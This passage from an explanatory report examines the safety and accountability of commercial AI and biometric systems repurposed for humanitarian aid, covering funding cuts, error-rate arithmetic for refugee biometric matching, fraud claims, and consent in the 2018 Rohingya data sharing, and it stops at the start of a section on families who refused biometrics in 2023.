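# Safety and accountability when commercial AI is repurposed for humanitarian crises

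## What does it mean to repurpose commercial AI for a humanitarian crisis?

Humanitarian agencies do much of their work with artificial intelligence (AI) that companies built for other customers. They register refugees with the kind of fingerprint and iris matching that banks and border police buy, answer questions with chatbots that run on general-purpose language models, and survey damage with off-the-shelf drones. Repurposing means using a product in a crisis for people, data or tasks its maker did not design or test it for. Much of this is routine, and some of it clearly helps. It becomes a safety problem when the maker's tests no longer match the conditions in which people depend on the product. If the product fails and the maker, the agency and whoever adapted it can each blame another, there is also an accountability problem.

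### The people and organisations involved

The phrase "affected people" covers refugees, people displaced inside their own countries and disaster survivors. About 117.8 million people were forcibly displaced at the end of 2025, including 35.6 million refugees under the mandate of UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, registers refugees and works for their legal protection. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) hands out food and cash. The UN's coordination office, OCHA, organises the joint response to each crisis and adds up what it will cost. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is not part of the UN and works mainly in armed conflicts, alongside national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as the International Rescue Committee (IRC)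 run clinics, schools and help lines, often through smaller local partners whose staff come from the communities they serve. To avoid duplication, the UN agencies and many NGOs divide the work by sector, such as shelter or health, with a group for each. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026) describes this "cluster system" and the steady movement of private military and security contractors into humanitarian work.

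Host governments decide whether agencies may operate, and they may want the agencies' records. Technology companies sell, lend or give the products to agencies. Donors, mostly rich governments, pay for the response and influence what information agencies collect. Spencer (2024) notes in *Humanitarian AI revisited* that large donors push for information traceable to individuals as proof that no aid is wasted.

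Those donors have cut deeply. International humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025 and by almost a third from its 2023 level, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary of the yearly count of aid money. The United States and Germany account for nearly nine in ten of the dollars lost in 2025. Humanitarian Action's *Under fire and under pressure* reports that American money for the UN's joint appeals fell from $11 billion in 2024 to $2.5 billion in 2025. Total funding had already dropped by 10% in 2024 after peaking in 2022, according to ALNAP's *The funding story of 2025*, so the American cuts hit agencies that were already shrinking.

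In practice, this means triage. According to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026* (2026), OCHA counted 252 million people in need in 2026 and asked for money to help about 143 million of them, and donors had supplied 30% of it halfway through the year. Agencies reached 95 million people that year, while 31 million with severe needs received nothing. OCHA attributed this gap to underfunding and lack of access in a UN News story on allAfrica (2026). The 2027 appeal is for $37 billion. By late November, UNHCR had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026. Its workforce has fallen from nearly 20,000 to just under 12,000 since 2024.

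A manager who has lost two colleagues in five has an obvious reason to consider software. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls this "the technology of humanitarian austerity". It is harder to establish whether the cuts have caused agencies to adopt AI, partly because so much of it arrives without anyone deciding to adopt it.

### Four ways in

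Purchase is the route with the most checks. The agency writes a specification, invites bids, tests the winning product against the specification and signs a contract. ICTworks, a website on technology in aid work, remarks that this procedure suits generators and tarpaulins. It works much less well for cloud software, because the supplier can keep changing the product after signing.

Agencies skip some of those steps when services are donated or free. Spencer writes that mapping companies increasingly offer free damage assessments after earthquakes. According to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), a UN initiative called Disha gets data and AI models from partners such as Google and McKinsey and passes them on to humanitarian organisations. Free licences for office software work in a similar way on a smaller scale. An agency that pays nothing may see little reason to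 run a tender, and it has little to bargain with if the company changes the terms.

Humanitarian staff also adopt AI tools on their own. The best figures come from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Of those who answered, 95.3% had used AI for work and 75% used it daily or weekly. Among those who use AI to support their work, 67.8% use commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 29.8% now use agents, meaning AI that takes actions on the user's behalf. Only 9% said that their organisation had integrated AI widely, and 23.3% said that it had a formal AI policy. Daily use is heaviest at local organisations, where only 13% of respondents reported a policy, compared with 31% at international NGOs and 39% at UN agencies. Staff use of AI that gets ahead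 of the employer is usually called "shadow AI", a term that appears in the headline for the survey's first round, the Academy's *Global study highlights 'Shadow AI' as humanitarian workers outpace organizations*.

The respondents selected themselves, and people who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do, so 95% is likely too high for the whole sector. Most of the use is for writing, translating and summarising, and fewer than one in ten respondents used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. Drafting a press release with a chatbot puts no refugee at risk, but pasting a case file into it might. Wide integration of AI rose by only 1.2 percentage points between the surveys of mid-2025 and January 2026, during the worst funding collapse on record. The share of respondents who felt that AI had made operations more efficient rose by 17.7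 points over the same period, to 64.6%. Eight months is a short period, and the two samples may differ, but so far austerity seems to have changed what individuals do and believe much more than what their organisations have formally adopted.

In the remaining and least visible route, a vendor adds AI features to software the agency already runs, through an update or an add-on. Coppi (2026) concludes in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* that AI often enters organisations this way. This conclusion rests largely on 70 interviews and desk research rather than an inventory of systems, so Coppi cannot give a proportion. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* also lists supplier-driven updates and plug-ins among the reasons a system changes after an agency deploys it. Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes a case outside humanitarian crises, in which a US nonprofit's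 chatbot began giving vulnerable users misleading and even harmful replies after a product update switched on unexpected AI features.

### What changes when the product moves

Suppose a mobile-phone company uses a chatbot to answer questions about bills. An NGO licenses the same product for a help line in a border town, where people who have just fled a war ask about registration, food, cash and asylum. The case is invented, but researchers and aid workers describe the difficulties it raises.

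The help line serves a different population from the phone company's customers, who write mostly in one or two major languages about a narrow range of topics. People write to the help line in dialects, with phonetic spelling and from borrowed phones, and some don't say outright what is wrong. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) report from their own continuing evaluation that language models do reasonably well with needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter, and less well with experiences shaped by fear, stigma or culture. A woman who writes that she no longer goes to the water point may be reporting a broken pump or an assault. Vinck and Pham were testing the analysis of qualitative data, not live chatbots, so applying their result to chatbots is an inference, but a chatbot has to interpret the same sort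 of sentence and do so immediately.

The purpose changes as well, and so do the consequences of a mistake. A customer given a wrong answer about a bill loses some money, which the company can refund, but someone given a wrong answer about an asylum deadline can lose their legal status. The phone company may well have judged the product by how many calls it saved, which is a poor measure of whether the advice was safe. To adapt the chatbot, the NGO will rewrite its instructions, load a directory of local services and perhaps connect it to a database of cases. Each of these is a field modification, meaning a change made after supply that alters how the system behaves. When the help line opens, nobody outside the NGO will have tested the modified system.

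A repurposed system also has to keep working. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Annan (2026), who heads research and innovation at the IRC, says her teams design for low bandwidth, old phones and dozens of languages. Upkeep is less visible and probably harder. Spencer explains that a model's accuracy can "drift", or decline over time, as the data or concepts it depends on change, and that AI systems need regular performance tests, often by outside specialists. The phone company's tariffs change a few times a year, and a team updates the chatbot when they do. In the border town, a distribution point may move overnight, and the person who kept the directory current may have left in the staff cuts.

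Some people may also want to harm the users. The phone company worries about fraudsters, but an armed group, a smuggler or a hostile government could use the help line's messages to learn who has crossed the border and what they are afraid of. Spencer points out that aid agencies have already suffered cyber attacks and have fewer means of defence than companies or governments, and that attackers can feed a model false data to make it err. The usual technical protections help less than people assume. Vinck and Pham note that encryption covers data in storage and in transit, but the model has to work on readable text. Even with names removed, someone can re-identify people by combining the data with another dataset, and data that identifies no one can still support harmful conclusions about a whole community.

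Finally, if the phone company's chatbot is useless, the customer can ring the call centre, complain to a regulator or change provider, and if enough customers leave, the company will realise that something is wrong. People in crisis, in Annan's words, "have the least power to refuse a technology, contest its errors, or walk away". Heavy traffic will look like success even if the help line is bad, because people will keep using it when it is the only source of information in town.

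### The rules that apply

Data-protection law distinguishes controllers from processors. The *Glossary of defined terms and abbreviations* of a handbook on data protection in humanitarian action defines a controller as the person or organisation that, alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The NGO that runs the help line is the controller and the chatbot company is its processor, at least formally. If the company keeps the messages to improve its own product, it is using them for its own purpose and may also be a controller.

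An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before anyone processes the data, of the risks to people and ways to reduce them. It works well when an organisation buys a tool, because someone can write it before the purchase. It works badly for the other routes, because there may be no such moment when an aid worker pastes case notes into a personal chatbot account or a vendor switches on a new feature overnight. Spencer also reports that some argue the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to international public organisations such as those of the UN, which would leave them to rely on their own internal policies.

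Aid workers also hold themselves to "do no harm", which the French NGO CartONG explains as not exposing people to additional risks through aid. The word "additional" means comparing a help line that uses a flawed chatbot with whatever people would otherwise have, which might be a trained adviser or a rumour.

Four principles guide humanitarian work. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs, and impartiality means helping according to need alone. Neutrality means taking no side in a conflict. Independence means keeping decisions free of other people's political, economic or military aims. A commercial product can make any of these harder to uphold. If the chatbot answers well in Arabic and badly in a minority language, the help people get depends on the language they speak, which is a failure of impartiality even though nobody intended it. If a supplier also works for one of the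 armies, the other side may stop trusting the NGO.

### The case for using it anyway

The ICRC, though cautious about digital tools, accepts in *10 Years of Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* that these tools, including AI, have improved the efficiency and reach of aid while bringing new problems. Annan goes much further. She starts with the people who now receive no aid and argues that humanitarian organisations should be among AI's strongest advocates.

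As an example of reach, she cites an AI mentor for teachers that runs on WhatsApp and is on course to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by the end of 2026, at about $0.20 a child. The IRC also plans to use satellite imagery to find children whom census records miss, so that vaccinators can reach them. It expects to find 10 to 20% more children at a cost per child up to 25% lower. These are the IRC's own figures for its own projects, and they are promising but thin evidence of benefit. The Nigerian figure measures how many children the tool reaches, not what they learn. The vaccination figures were still a forecast in October 2026, with pilots in Somalia due to begin the following quarter.

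Repurposed commercial AI can plausibly speed up a humanitarian response. Disha's software compares satellite images from before and after a disaster, such as the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, to show which buildings are damaged. Another Disha project uses anonymised phone data to show where people are fleeing. This information can help rescue teams avoid losing hours by driving to the wrong district. UNHCR has built an assistant that helps refugees' lawyers find the rights available under a given country's law, and a trained person reads its output before anyone relies on it.

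Some places are too dangerous for staff. After losing a number of drivers, WFP is preparing to test trucks that a driver can steer from a distance. The argument for these trucks is close to the argument for the principle of humanity itself, since the alternative is to send another driver or to send no food.

More cautious researchers accept some of this. Vinck and Pham agree that AI can help with translation, summaries and the analysis of what affected people have already told agencies. Annan says that people in crisis should never be anyone's test case, and that the IRC tries to break its tools before releasing them. Annan and the other two differ over what has to come first. She emphasizes testing and human oversight, while Vinck and Pham hold that a system whose output helps decide who gets aid should not go ahead until the people affected can appeal and a named human has the authority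 to reverse the result.

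## How does biometric registration of refugees work, and whom can it wrongly exclude?

In biometric registration, software compares a person's fingerprints, irises or face with stored records, and aid workers use the result to decide whether to register them or give them a ration. By early 2020, eight in ten UNHCR-registered refugees over age five had a biometric record, according to the *UNHCR-WFP joint update on use of biometrics* (2020).

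The software can mistake a newcomer for someone already registered, which makes the newcomer appear to be registering twice. It can also fail to match registered refugees to their own records. Even when the matching works, a refugee can go hungry because the database is out of date or a rule bars a relative from collecting their food.

### From the first scan to the ration

Staff first interview the new arrival and record names, family members and place of origin. People who fled without papers can still register, according to Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*. Staff then usually capture the person's fingerprints, irises or face and store them for later comparison, a step called enrolment. UNHCR's main tool for this is the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS). According to Axel Haberkorn on UNHCR's website, BIMS takes ten fingerprints, images of both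 irises and a face photograph from everyone aged five or older, and holds almost 12 million records.

Some fingerprints are hard to read. UNHCR's software keeps capturing for 30 seconds, lowering its quality standard from a high starting point to the minimum the agency will accept, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*. This lets more people register, but those with the worst fingerprints probably have the worst images on file, and every later check depends on those images.

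The system turns each image into a template, a compact numerical description of features such as the points where a fingerprint's ridges end or fork. Accenture's *Biometric Identity Management System* (2016), a presentation by the company that built BIMS, describes how a server in the camp checks the template against local records and queues it for a central server, which compares it with the records UNHCR holds worldwide. This is deduplication, a one-to-many (1:N) search for an earlier registration by the same person. If a stored record looks too similar, the system opens an "adjudication case" and sends it back to the local office. A false match at this stage therefore does not automatically exclude anyone, but the refugee then depends on a staff member to notice the mistake.

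At a food distribution, a refugee presents a card linked to one record and scans a finger or an eye to show that the record is theirs. The scan is compared only with that record, which is called verification (1:1). In Kenya's camps this takes a few seconds per household, according to UNHCR and WFP. UNHCR's *Registration tools* adds that a household can name somebody else to collect on its behalf.

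A former WFP employee told the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, who investigated Kenya's systems for The Elephant, that staff can try the iris if the fingerprint fails. UNHCR's *Verification Exercise SOP template* (2018), a model procedure for re-checking a registered population, provides an on-site "litigation desk" for disputes that a second scan cannot settle. Without a good fallback, a refugee whose scan fails to match can lose a month's food rather than be delayed ten minutes.

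### The systems and the companies behind them

UNHCR's other biometric system, from the company IrisGuard, takes two iris scans and a face photograph. UNHCR introduced it in Jordan for refugees from Syria. Shops and banks can query it, so a refugee can pay in a camp supermarket or withdraw money from a Cairo Amman Bank cash machine by looking into a camera, with no card or PIN. Biometric Update reports that BIMS, IrisGuard or both operate in over 95 countries.

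Accenture won the BIMS contract through a 2012 tender and built the system around its own identity platform. Lepapa found an archived company document that lists components from WCC, Green Bit, GenKey, Warwick Warp, IriTech, SmartSensors and Cognitec. UNHCR now also uses devices from Integrated Biometrics, IriTech and Thales. Accenture also sells to American border and immigration agencies, so much of the technology is used outside humanitarian work. Accenture (2015) describes a four-week pilot of BIMS at Dzaleka refugee camp in Malawi in late 2013, which is more field testing than most repurposed products get.

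WFP built its own platform, SCOPE, which stores who should receive aid and records what they collect. SCOPE can hold biometrics, but it can also run on names and printed cards. WFP (2021) rated it "major improvement needed" in an internal audit. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) examined the part of the platform that tracks food rather than cash. By June 2025, only Ethiopia had completed the rollout, with 17 other country offices under way, and WFP had not yet defined what checking deliveries household by household should involve. An agency that does not compare the list of people due food with the list of those who received it will struggle to notice anyone its system has turned away.

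### UNHCR's plans for faces

Until recently, UNHCR used face photographs mostly for identity cards and files. In 2016 it avoided automated face matching because the technology worked poorly in outdoor light in camps, according to a UN document that Lepapa cites. Face recognition has since improved a great deal, and UNHCR has lost much of its staff.

Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that UNHCR plans to add a face check to its online portal, check families remotely at intervals, and print faces on credentials as QR codes. It may also use faces to find duplicate registrations. An aid worker with an ordinary phone could scan the code and compare the face with the person standing there, without an internet connection. Software must shrink even a small photograph (112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 bytes) roughly fortyfold to fit it in the code alongside a digital signature. At that size, checks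 for doctored photographs become unreliable, so UNHCR would have to run them at enrolment.

Old photographs may be another obstacle. UNHCR had face photographs for 15.8 million of the 19 million people in its database when it began an initiative to improve their quality, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR adopting biometric face image quality standard for refugee ID documents*. Ryo Inoue, writing for UNHCR, describes tests of lighter scanners in heat, dust and bright sunlight, and plans for unattended kiosks where refugees verify themselves. Remote checks and kiosks would save staff time, but they would also remove the person who now suggests trying the other hand when a scan fails.

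### One threshold, two kinds of error

Matching software produces a similarity score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that the system wrongly rejects. For a given algorithm and set of images, raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

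Innovatrics, a face-recognition company that co-sponsored the workshop where UNHCR presented its plans, tested one of its own algorithms with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million. That sounds extremely safe. But deduplication compares each newcomer with everyone on file, so the expected number of false matches is the number of records multiplied by the false match rate. For a database of 1.13 million records, about the scale of refugee registration in Uganda, one search gives:

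1,130,000 × 0.000001 = 1.13 expected false matches

If the comparisons are independent, an honest newcomer has about a 68% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A site that registers 1,000 people a day would produce about 1,130 false matches daily for staff to sort out. To get only one false match per hundred searches, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 113 million. With 12 million records, the rate would have to be one in 1.2 billion. Such rates are much easier to reach with ten fingers and two irises combined than with a single photograph. The tighter threshold will miss more real duplicates, so the agency will hand out some double rations, but fewer honest people will be accused. NIST's *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a presentation by the US standards institute, lists error rates for searches of large populations separately from those for single comparisons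 because the two tasks behave so differently.

In verification, the false non-match rate matters more. Innovatrics ran the same test on two sets of photographs, before and after compressing them for a QR code:

| Photographs | False non-match rate | Genuine people rejected per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Visa photos, uncompressed | 0.28% | 280 |
| Visa photos, compressed | up to 1.2% | up to 1,200 |
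| Identity-card photos, uncompressed | 1.66% | 1,660 |
| Identity-card photos, compressed | up to 3.61% | up to 3,610 |

In the worst case, compression roughly doubles the errors on identity-card photographs. Switching from visa photographs to identity-card photographs, with no compression, multiplies errors by six. The choice of test data can therefore matter more than the technology being tested, so none of these figures can be assumed to hold in a refugee camp.

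These rates also cover only the first attempt, before any retry or fallback. Food distribution does not need a false match rate as low as one in a million, since an impostor would also have to hold the right card. An agency could accept a rate of one in ten thousand and reject fewer genuine people. But refugees often go through verification every month. If a 3.61% rejection rate applied at random, about 36% of people would be rejected at least once a year. In practice, rejections will not be random, because people with worn fingers or a bad photograph will tend to be rejected repeatedly.

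### Worn fingers and small children

A WFP source told Lepapa that fingerprint scans failed because of dirt, moisture and damage from manual work such as construction. Children's hands and faces grow after enrolment. Older people often have drier skin and fainter ridges, and cataract surgery can alter an iris. Visa applicants, by contrast, mostly sit still in good light and can return with a better photograph.

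A pilot in Malawi measured how well refugees' biometrics could be captured, though not how often people were wrongly excluded. Accenture enrolled 16,849 refugees, taking an average of 2 minutes 11 seconds each. Among people aged four and over, 87% gave more than four good fingerprints, 12% gave poor ones and 1% gave none. Iris scans worked better in this age group, with at least one good image from 98% of people and none from 1%. Among children under four, 96% gave no fingerprints, and this group accounted for 91% of the 314 suspected duplicates. These results seem to support UNHCR's minimum age of five.

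A failure rate of one per cent affects 10,000 people in every million. The second biometric will work for most of them unless the same people fail both, and Accenture did not report how many did. In a later sample of 76,000 enrolled people, 98% of fingerprints were of adequate quality, but that figure excludes anyone who could not give any.

All of this measures whether a scanner can capture an image, not whether the system recognises the same person months later in field conditions. UNHCR does not appear to have published a false non-match rate from a working distribution point, although it told Lepapa that BIMS undergoes regular reviews of its technical performance and data quality.

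The 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women that Caribou cites in its warning about face recognition comes from an old test of software that guesses gender from a photograph. It should not be used as the error rate for matching two pictures of one person, which is a different task. Error rates in refugee databases may still differ by skin colour, and UNHCR did not directly answer when Lepapa asked whether any of its systems had shown bias.

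### Who has gone without food

The most useful count of exclusion is of households missing from the database, rather than people the scanner failed to match. *The Biometrically Verified Food Distribution (BVFD) Challenge* (Ogeno, 2019) studied the Palabek settlement in northern Uganda before and after biometric checks began there. In October 2018, 80 of the 996 households in one zone (8%) got no food because they were not yet in the database. That is more than double the worst rate in Innovatrics' test, and more accurate scanning would not have prevented it. The figure comes from one zone in one month, in a new settlement with a new system, so it cannot be generalized to Uganda as a whole. The reported numbers were smaller elsewhere in Palabek, with about 32 households in another zone that July, and four and about ten families in two others.

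Ogeno also found staff turning away children under 14 who came for their family's ration. Women headed three-quarters of the settlement's households, and a mother at work or at home with a baby may have nobody older to send. The age limit was among the most frequent complaints at the litigation desk, and the complaint is fair because the rule assumed that every household has an adult free to collect food. Ogeno proposed letting registered children collect from the age of five, but sending a child that young to fetch a sack of maize creates its own protection problem.

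Biometric matching sometimes fails. For *Challenges and risks associated with biometric-enabled cash assistance*, Siad (2024) interviewed Haroun, a mechanic in Kenya's Dadaab camp, who missed a month's food money because the system did not detect his fingerprints. He said his wife scans hers when this happens. Other refugees told Siad of similar trouble. These interviews show that harm occurs, but not how often. Lepapa cites the scholar Mirca Madianou's estimate that UNHCR's 2002 iris system, which screened Afghans returning from Pakistan, might have wrongly denied at least 11,800 claimants, though nobody identified the individuals.

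The agencies are poorly equipped to provide a better number. A 2022 independent evaluation for WFP concluded that digital technology had made the agency's work in difficult environments more effective and efficient, but risked shifting harm onto the people it serves. The evaluators' summary lists a "lack of monitoring of exclusion risks" among the weaknesses.

### Does it reduce fraud?

The strongest claim of success comes from Kenya, where UNHCR and WFP reported that fingerprint checks at food distributions, introduced in 2013, saved $1.5 million a month. The system cost $5.1 million to develop, test and roll out, so on those figures it paid for itself in under four months. The agencies attributed most of the saving to a fall in illegitimate ration cards, such as those held by Kenyans registered as refugees or sold by refugees who had since left.

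I would be surprised if none of that were real, but it needs careful reading.

A drop in the number of claimants does not necessarily mean a drop in fraud, because it would also include anyone the scanner failed to recognise or who stayed away out of fear. The scholar Gianluca Iazzolino found that Somali refugees in Kenya worried that biometrics would help the police control their movements. Lepapa reports that a 2016 audit of BIMS found that the effect of biometrics on fraud was difficult to assess. *Audit of the Biometric Identity Management System* (2016), by the UN's internal auditors, OIOS, also called for more guidance to country operations on using the system.

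Duplicate biometric records can be a poor guide to how much food is stolen, as in Ethiopia. WFP paused relief and refugee food aid there in June 2023 after allegations of diversion. Until then, it had delivered relief food to local authorities based on total headcounts, with little idea who ate it. By May 2025 it had biometrics for 671,000 people. An internal audit, WFP (2025), counted 33,391 duplicate biometric records, of which only 943 appeared in transactions where somebody collected food.

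The Ethiopian office also had not started biometric checks at the handover of relief food, because it was still buying the devices. Donors and partners praised its reforms, but these comprised 37 measures and raised costs by an estimated $88.9 million, mostly to work through NGOs instead of regional governments. Neither the improvements nor the added costs can be attributed entirely to biometrics. WFP's investigators found no evidence of a large-scale scheme by its staff or partners to divert food before distribution, but they found substantial resale afterwards. Recipients were selling part of their food to pay for things like soap, clean water and transport, which fingerprint checks do not prevent.

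In Somalia, the theft happened after aid was delivered. UN investigators collected data from 55 sites for displaced people and found aid diversion at every one, according to TimesLIVE's *EU temporarily holds back food aid in Somalia* (2023), though they did not estimate the amount. Biometric checks can correctly identify a family but cannot stop a camp gatekeeper from demanding a share of its money afterwards. WFP's management responded to a related audit by promising to invest more in registration, targeting and cash delivery to limit gatekeepers' influence. Better registration could help if gatekeepers control who gets onto the list, but it does much less to prevent them from taking aid after delivery.

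Biometrics very probably reduce double registration and the use of other people's cards, but it is much less clear whether the savings outweigh the costs. Oxfam's *Questioning the use of biometric technology in humanitarian response* reports that a 2018 study Oxfam commissioned from the Engine Room, a nonprofit, found no effort by the main organisations using biometrics to compare their cost with the cost of fraud. Five years later, the Engine Room's *Biometrics in the humanitarian sector* still found limited evidence of a clear benefit.

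### Checking identity without biometrics

Agencies responding to the war in Ukraine mostly did without biometrics. Siad describes how they used tax numbers, driving licences and passports to identify people for cash payments. Ukraine's government and many NGOs objected to biometric collection, though, and Ukrainians already had those documents, while many refugees elsewhere have no papers.

In Chad, WFP assisted 1.3 million refugees and 1.6 million people from host communities in 2025. Refugees show a refugee card and a ration card and pass a biometric check. WFP requires neither biometrics nor a PIN for short-term aid to host communities. According to an internal audit published in April (WFP, 2026), the reasons were the cost of biometrics, low literacy, a lack of reliable national identity cards and a wish to use less invasive methods for short programmes.

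The auditors judged that this increased the risk of fraud. Anyone holding an activated card could collect the aid loaded on it, and WFP's tracking system listed 184,000 printed cards as undistributed. The auditors reported no theft by this route and said some of the cards might have been handed out without being recorded. They recommended tighter custody of the cards and better checks at distribution sites where PINs or biometrics are not feasible, but did not tell WFP to scan everyone.

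The same agency therefore gives aid to two large groups in Chad, one with biometric checks and one without. The audit did not compare the groups' losses, costs and wrongful refusals. Although the groups differ in other ways, that comparison would be better evidence of the value of biometrics than a savings figure from Kenya.

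## Can people who depend on aid refuse to give their data?

A refugee can refuse to give fingerprints, but where people must register to get food, refusing can mean losing food aid. In Bangladesh, up to 400 Rohingya families refused and lost their rations. In 2018, UNHCR asked the Rohingya to consent to at least some uses of their data. It now relies mainly on its own mandate, which does not require anyone's consent.

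### What valid consent requires

UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and clear" agreement, and people must be able to withdraw it later. These conditions are all difficult to meet at a registration desk.

A person is informed only if they understand what will happen to their data, who will receive it and what could go wrong. UNHCR's *Guidance on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* (2018) says staff should explain this in simple language, including every planned transfer to a government or partner. Nobody knows all the risks of biometrics. *Biometrics* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of the ICRC's data-protection handbook, raises the possibility that an iris scan taken today will one day reveal genetic information.

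Consent is free only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. UNHCR accepts in the same guidance that people may not be able to do this when they need food or cash and have no other income. Pressure alone does not make consent invalid. A patient with appendicitis can validly consent to surgery despite having little real choice, since the surgeon did not cause the illness. But an aid organisation that asks for a fingerprint at registration also helps decide who gets food, so it can itself be a source of the pressure to agree.

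Specific consent covers a stated purpose. UNHCR tells its staff that "protection" is too vague a purpose and that they should name the actual use, such as checking identity when people collect food. If UNHCR later wants to use the data for voluntary repatriation and did not say so at the start, it needs fresh consent. This requirement is meant to prevent function creep, the use of data for a purpose people were not told about when they provided it.

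An agency can promise to let people withdraw their data, but it cannot delete the copy a government already has, only the record in its own database. The person also cannot get new fingerprints.

### The Rohingya registration of 2018

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship. Human Rights Watch reports that more than 800,000 fled or were driven into Bangladesh from 2016 onwards, and its 2021 investigation is the main independent source on what happened to their data. In November 2017, Bangladesh and Myanmar agreed on terms for sending refugees back. Bangladesh had to supply lists of names so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible, but its own first registration lacked enough detail about families and places of origin.

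UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and the two began jointly registering refugees that June. Staff recorded each family's members, home village and relatives abroad, and took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. UNHCR shared much of this data with the government. Bangladesh then gave refugees aged about 12 and over a Smart Card, an identity card linked to their biometrics, which they needed to get food, health care and other services.

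UNHCR also wanted to establish where people had lived in Myanmar. It had good reason to, since most Rohingya had no papers to prove it and a verified record could support their right to go home. UNHCR persuaded Bangladesh to put a commitment on the card that its holder should be protected from forced return. But a record could support a later return without being sent to Myanmar right away, and UNHCR itself considered return unsafe.

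Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return.

According to Human Rights Watch, Myanmar received analogue photographs, thumbprint images and biographical details. UNHCR told the investigators that it did not help draw up the lists, but that those submitted from 2019 onwards used analogue versions of data it had collected. Bangladesh's foreign minister said the lists contained all the data the government held on each person, but there is no specific evidence that Myanmar received iris scans or the digital templates that matching software uses. A thumbprint on paper is less useful than ten digital fingerprints, though anyone with a scanner can digitise it.

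In 2025, UNHCR stated that it "does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data" with Myanmar. This fits the earlier account because Bangladesh, not UNHCR, sent the lists. But Myanmar did receive biometric data under UNHCR's own 2018 guidance, which counts photographs and fingerprints as biometric data and does not require them to be digital.

### Did the refugees agree?

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed or taken part in the registration.

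Of the 24 refugees, 23 said they had believed that registration was only a headcount and a way to get the card and services. They described giving their details to an officer at a computer, signing nothing, and leaving with a receipt printed only in English. The receipt had a "yes" or "no" box for sharing the data with Myanmar. One of the three interviewees who could read English noticed after leaving that the officer had ticked "yes" without asking him.

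The remaining refugee did remember the question. "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card," he told the investigators.

UNHCR denies this account. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff explained the purposes of registration to every family, counselled people in their own languages and asked separately whether their data could be shared with Myanmar. UNHCR also says that staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that those who refused received the same aid as everyone else.

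Twenty-four people are far too few to show how many Rohingya misunderstood. They were also an unusual group, because 21 of them were on lists of people Myanmar had cleared for return, while only about 5% of all the names submitted had been cleared. If Bangladesh didn't submit the names of refugees who said no, a group made up mostly of people on those lists was unlikely to include them. The interviews also took place about two years or more after many people had registered, and people can easily forget one question from a long appointment.

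Some of the evidence does not depend on the sample, however. The receipt was in English. In September 2018, a UNHCR officer told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the Smart Card was not associated with repatriation. The officer said that Bangladesh would share limited information about people's identities and villages with Myanmar, but not that this would be used to assess who could return. That November, another official told Reuters that the data collection was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says that Reuters quoted this selectively and that UNHCR staff consistently distinguished checking eligibility from actual returns, which is a real distinction but one that a frightened person could easily miss.

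UNHCR staff also told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them, and the agency conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. Many people therefore very probably did not give informed consent, even if staff asked everyone the question. The case of the man who remembered the question shows that consent may not have been free either, because being allowed to refuse does not help someone who believes they would then have to go without the card.

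UNHCR said the vast majority agreed but did not tell Human Rights Watch how many refused. Bangladesh was hosting about 880,000 Rohingya in mid-2021, so the 830,000 names on its lists equal roughly 94% of that population. Either almost everyone agreed, or Bangladesh did not use the answers to filter its lists. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and the earliest lists may not have used UNHCR's data, so a count of refusals would be much better evidence.

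UNHCR's policy also required an impact assessment before a data-sharing arrangement of this kind. The agency said it had not done a "full-fledged" one, but had done several risk assessments and written safeguards into the agreement. Human Rights Watch objected that the assessments did not seem to consider Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s. UNHCR should surely have considered that history first, because it was helping to establish who could go back.

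The known harm from the data sharing is more limited than the risk it created. All 21 interviewees who had been cleared for return left their homes and hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them back. That is a harm, although Bangladesh had not forcibly returned anyone from the camps by the time of the investigation. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. One man worried that Myanmar had cleared him as a trap, because his name was also on its list of suspected members of an armed group. Nothing in his account shows that the shared data put him on that list.

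### The families who refused in 2023

In May 2023, UNHCR announced a mandatory update of records in the Nayapara and Kutupalong registered camps, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. Everyone aged five and over had to give biometrics. UNHCR warned that anyone who did not take part would lose access to aid.

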